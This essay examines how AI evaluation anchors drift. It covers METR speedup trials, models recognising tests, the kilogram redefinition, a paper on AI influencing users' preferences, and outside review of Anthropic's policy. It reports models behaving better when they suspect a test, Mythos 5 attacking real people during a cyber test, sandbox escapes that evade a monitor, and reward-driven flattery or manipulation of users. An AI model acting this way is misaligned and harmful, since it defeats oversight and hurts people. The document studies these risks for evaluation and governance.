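The figures suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up. METR thinks this is likely, but calls the data very weak evidence of how large the change was. More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

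Random assignment doesn't solve this, because developers chose which tasks to submit beforehand. The comparison is fair for the submitted tasks, but those are no longer typical. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and cuts the other 40 to 2 hours, which reduces the average time across all the tasks by 32%. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the trial measures a reduction of only 11%. With all 40 held back, it measures none. The measured benefit can therefore shrink as tools improve, because developers hold back more tasks.

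After the assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR expects that, on balance, the selection of people and tasks made its estimate of the speedup too low.

The opposite error is possible in the longer run. Developers who rarely work by hand may get slower at it, which would increase the measured speedup even if the tools stayed the same.

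METR is considering several design changes. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but the work studied would be less natural. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make developers less selective about tasks, but it would probably drive away more of the people who rely on AI and make differences harder to detect. None of these changes would recover the 2025 group, for whom working without AI was still ordinary. The past pace of work is on record, though, which is a practical argument for thresholds like Anthropic's that refer to the pace of research before AI contributed much.

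### When a model recognises the test

A test changes when models start to recognise it, even if the questions, the judge and the scoring stay the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

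The 96% is consistent with Anthropic's 43% for the same model, because the possibility of a test can come up in a model's reasoning without affecting its choice.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort comparisons with older models. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of runs when they think the situation is real and in 2% when they suspect a test. If the older model suspects a test in 30% of runs and the newer one in 96%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 7.6% to about 2.3% only because the newer model suspects a test more often.

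- older model: 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 10% = 7.6%
- newer model: 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% = 2.3%

The measured rate falls by more than two-thirds, although the two models would behave identically in real use. In equating terms, the common questions now measure something different for one of the models.

A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it believes that nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad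 behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of the test. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because either one would raise them.

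Comparing only the runs in which neither model suspected a test would leave a small, non-random sample. With 96% awareness, only 40 of 1,000 runs would remain, and at a 10% rate of misbehaviour only 4 of those would be bad. The 40 might be the scenarios with the least temptation, or the ones in which the model noticed the test without writing it down.

AISI's sandbox test shows how much a score can depend on which runs are counted. The models had to get out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures leave out runs in which a model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of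 the time would have had nearly the same overall rate. The 45% is still the better measure of what Mythos 5.2 can do when it tries.

A better way to separate awareness from behaviour is to run the same scenario in more and less realistic forms and measure how much the model's behaviour differs. AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use models. But a more realistic version is a new test, and if a new model misbehaves more often in it than an older model did in the previous version, that may be because the older model recognised the previous version as a test and behaved well. The evaluator has to run the older model in the realistic version too, which is possible only while the provider still offers that model.

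## Telling a justified update from drift, and fixing the anchor

Every kind of reference point sometimes needs to change. A frozen policy can hold training back, a calibration set can stop resembling the traffic, and a test can become too easy. Since refusing all changes is no solution, people need a way to tell a justified update from drift. Four criteria seem reasonable:

- Evidence supports the change, and that evidence doesn't depend on the behaviour under judgement.
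- Someone has recorded the decision as a change of standard.
- The original reference remains available for comparison.
- The person who approves the change does not gain from it.

All four catch real failures, but each also gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### Where the criteria go wrong

Evidence is independent, in the sense that matters here, if it would probably have looked different had the behaviour been bad. A ratio expresses this:

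P(evidence if the behaviour is acceptable) / P(evidence if it is harmful)

When an operator keeps resetting a monitor to flag 1% of traffic, the alarm rate stays at about 1% whether or not harm has risen, so a steady rate can't justify the resets. Planted harmful cases are much better evidence. The monitor is about 380 times as likely to catch at least 10 of 20 planted cases if its recall is still 75% as it is if its recall has fallen to 20%.

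Strictly requiring independent evidence would block some good updates, though. If a chatbot starts answering questions about medicine doses that its frozen reference refused, the best evidence is what happens to the people who get the answers. That evidence isn't independent, because the chatbot affects both who asks and what they report. Sources that look independent can also share an error. If three reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but in up to 20% when they rely on the same summary.

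A recorded decision shows that somebody chose the new standard, but not that the standard is good. NASA formally waived its requirements for the O-rings before the Challenger disaster. Anthropic (2026) gives a more ordinary case on the page where it keeps the history of its safety policy. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because short deadlines had led to rushed tests. A company might make such a change to loosen an inconvenient rule or to correct a bad one. Outsiders can't tell from the record which it was, but they can see the missed deadline next to the reason for the change. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds an aim to avoid lowering safety goals simply because the company can't reach them.

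A judge who gains nothing from a change may still lose from it. A regulator who takes the blame for accidents, but not for research that never happens, may reject a looser filter even if it would help vaccine researchers and add no risk. Disinterested judges also tend to know less about a system than the people who built it.

Comparing a model with the original reference exposes a ratchet, but the comparison is misleading if the original was flawed. A chatbot that has stopped flattering its users will be far from a reference that flattered them, even though the change is an improvement. The comparison is even less informative when the original also defines the standard for judging changes.

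### The kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum–iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. Many countries held official copies, which metrologists checked against the original only three times, in 1889, in 1948 and around 1989. By the last check, the original had become lighter relative to its copies by perhaps 50 micrograms, or 50 parts per billion.

Nobody could tell which had changed. The original's mass was one kilogram by definition, so officially the copies had grown heavier. But the original might have lost material, or the copies might have gained some, or both might have happened. The copies were made of the same alloy and stored in similar conditions, so they could also have drifted together with the original. Metrologists could not rule out a common drift of up to about 1,000 micrograms over a century, twenty times the divergence they had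 measured.

Having many copies helped explain some changes. One American copy, K4, lost 41 micrograms relative to the original over 110 years. Another, K20, was 39 micrograms below the original in both 1889 and 1989. Laboratories used K4 much more often, so wear probably explains its loss.

In 2019, metrologists replaced the cylinder with the Planck constant, which relates the frequency of light to its energy, and fixed its value at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A joule-second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. Other constants already defined the metre and the second, so fixing this number also fixes the kilogram. A laboratory can now establish the unit with a Kibble balance, which measures the electric current and voltage needed to hold up a weight.

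Metrologists measured the Planck constant in terms of the old kilogram, then chose its fixed value so that the size of the unit would not jump. This is a form of equating, as with two versions of a test. The change meets all four criteria about as well as any change could. It also lets people measure the cylinder's mass and find that it isn't exactly one kilogram.

### Whether alignment has such a constant

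The Planck constant is a good anchor because no laboratory can alter it and because the new definition of the kilogram still refers to the same quantity as the old one. Each candidate anchor in alignment has only one of these two properties.

| Candidate | Can the judged system change it? | Does it measure what people want? |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum of a frozen model | No | No, it only shows that the copy is intact |
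| Proof checker | No, if the checker is sound and people fix the statement to prove | Only the property in that statement |
| Count of deaths or injuries | Only by causing or preventing them, or by corrupting the records | Partly, since many harms leave no such count |
| Human approval | Yes | More closely than the others, with errors |

A frozen model is a better standard than the cylinder in one respect. Digital copies don't wear, and a checksum (a short number computed from the file) reveals even a tiny change. If a new model and its frozen reference diverge, the developer knows which one moved. But the divergence doesn't show which one behaves better. To find that out, the developer usually has to ask people.

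### When the system changes the people who judge it

People's judgements can change too, and an AI system can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about health instead of helping her eat better. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

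The paper extends the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with a probability that depends on the action a

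reward for the step, as judged by θ: R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same step can therefore earn different rewards under different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. They define influence relative to an inaction baseline, so the AI influences a person if the person's θ would have developed differently had the AI done nothing. They acknowledge that inaction is difficult to define.

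In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates each step of this influence at −100, and his influenced self rates it at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI influences Bob at all ten steps and he judges each one as it happens, the first scores −100 and the other nine score +100 each, for a total of 800. His original self would score all ten steps at −1,000, and his final self would score them at +1,000. The table shows how the paper's eight notions of alignment apply to this case.

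| Notion | Preferences that judge each step | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he holds at that moment | Influences him | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final | Those he holds at the end | Influences him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Initial | Those he held at the start | Nothing | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have held without the AI | Nothing | Gives up on helping him improve them |
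| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the AI may not change their course | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Nothing | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All he could reach, each with a veto | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

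Carroll and colleagues match these notions to existing methods. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning resemble the real-time version because they count clicks as they occur. Standard RLHF resembles the final version because people rate a reply after reading it, so a reply can score higher by flattering them or hiding information. Learning a reward model once and optimizing it over long conversations comes closest to the initial version. Retraining that reward model later may not correct the influence, because if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one, and his new feedback will make the influenced preferences the new reference point.

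The paper also proves a result for the case where influence is permanent and there are only two possible reward functions. If the influenced person's average reward per step can exceed the best average without influence by some fixed margin, an AI that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will always choose influence. For example, an initial loss of 100 points is recovered after 100 steps if each later step gains one point. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. A system that looks one step ahead will show clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

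Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change that person against their later interest. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The natural-shifts version has the same result, because without the AI he would have kept the ambition and never acted on it.

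ParetoUD is the paper's own cautious proposal. A policy qualifies only if

expected reward under θ ≥ expected reward of inaction under θ, for every reachable θ

The AI picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. This rule allows a tutor to change a pupil's tastes if every version of the pupil would rate the lessons at least as highly as no lessons. But every reachable version has a veto, including versions that only manipulation would produce. If only inaction qualifies, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

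Their examples are simple and use invented numbers, so they prove that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Perhaps more importantly, the formal model can't be used to tell which influence is legitimate. With the same numbers, Bob could be a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many parents would approve. As with the kilogram, the divergence between the earlier and later preferences doesn't show which to trust.

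### Replies and later work

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes ParetoUD as evidence that robustness alone makes alignment trivial, since the safest policy is often to do nothing. It argues that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers should govern it responsibly instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. This is a fair criticism of a rule that forbids teaching. But someone then has to decide which influence is responsible, and a company that profits from its users' attention is a poor choice.

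One way to tell a justified update from drift is to ask why the preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that the mechanisms behind shifts in moral preferences over time seem to vary a lot between people. Developers have a reason to follow a later answer that reflects more careful thought, but they may have a reason to keep the earlier one if the person considered only some of the information when giving the later answer. The two answers alone don't show why the preference changed, so developers need other evidence, such as the person's reasons or a record of what they read.

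*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, studying how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the structure of their social network. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar extension, in which θ stands for the combined preferences of a group. A group adds a difficulty, because its average preferences can change when some members leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

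### What each anchor costs

None of the criteria reliably identifies a good update, so limiting the damage from a bad one also matters. Four general anchors are available for this.

| Anchor | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | It discourages good changes along with bad ones | The original was faulty or no longer fits the task |
| Cumulative limit on change | Good changes use up the allowance too | The harmful change is small, or someone restarts the count |
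| Absolute limit on harm | Measuring rare harm takes many tests | Someone chose a bad number, or the test stops measuring the harm |
| Outside keeper | Time, money and access to confidential material | The keeper sees too little or depends on the company |

Double-reference training, verified calibration sets and fixed-year risk baselines all use some kind of frozen original. That original has to stay usable as well as unchanged. An outsider who holds a checksum can verify that a stored model is the same file, but an evaluator also needs permission and equipment to run the model.

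A cumulative limit needs a sensible way to add up steps. Adding up KL divergences greatly understates the total, as the shifting bell curve in the first section showed. For bell curves of equal width, the size of a shift in standard deviations is

√(2 × KL)

Each of the twenty steps in that example then counts as 0.2, and the total is 4, which corresponds to the correct 4²/2 = 8 nats. For such curves, the total never understates the distance, but it overstates the distance when changes cancel. For example, ten steps forward and ten back also add up to 4, even though there is no net movement. A running total is therefore most useful when nobody can compare directly with the original.

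Anthropic's 2024 policy had a cumulative trigger that required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If each version raises it by 30%, no single step comes near the limit, but the total increase passes fourfold at the sixth version, because 1.3⁶ is about 4.8. The count restarts after each assessment, so the trigger requires repeated assessments but doesn't cap the total increase, which can reach 256-fold over four such intervals.

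The current policy requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Small capability gains still add up under this rule, but someone has to judge when the total is significant.

An absolute limit doesn't move with other models, but checking it can take many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of cases, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent trials with no failures. For a limit of one case in a million, the number rises to about 3 million. The trials are informative only if the model behaves in them as it does in use.

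The keepers of the standard kilogram shared control of it. Opening the vault took three independently controlled keys, and the national copies let others detect a divergence that they could not have detected from the definition alone. AI companies have so far kept much more control over what outsiders see.

### Outside review and change records at AI companies

METR has tried several arrangements for outside review. Anthropic gave it both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of the report covered in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one outside group could view four companies. METR also keeps records of its own changes. When Anthropic planned corrections to its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published its original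 and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences.

The terms of such reviews limit how well they can serve as anchors. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

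A later project gave METR much more access but gave readers less evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't examine it.

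Anthropic's policy now sets conditions for outside reviewers. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions, or when the Trust requests one. It does not require outside review of changes to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose and the board approves in consultation with the Trust.

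The company's change records are more complete. It publishes old versions of the policy, marked-up comparisons for many revisions, and a reason for each change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of past goals. In February 2026, the company set a goal to be, by January 2027, at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. Because the original wording is still available, readers can ask whether the comparison also covered chemical weapons.

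The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good example to check against the four criteria. The company recorded the change and its reason, kept the old wording online, and listed the change again in its August risk report. The reason concerned what the threshold should detect, so it didn't rely on the models' own behaviour. But the people who proposed the change run a company that benefits from a harder-to-reach threshold. A full comparison would also require judging the same models under both wordings.

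The later evidence is mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed it had determined that it met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not consider Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold. If the July revision was an attempt to avoid the threshold, it delayed that finding by four months at most. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead also covers models it will imminently develop, so the finding could trigger that promise before any released model qualifies.
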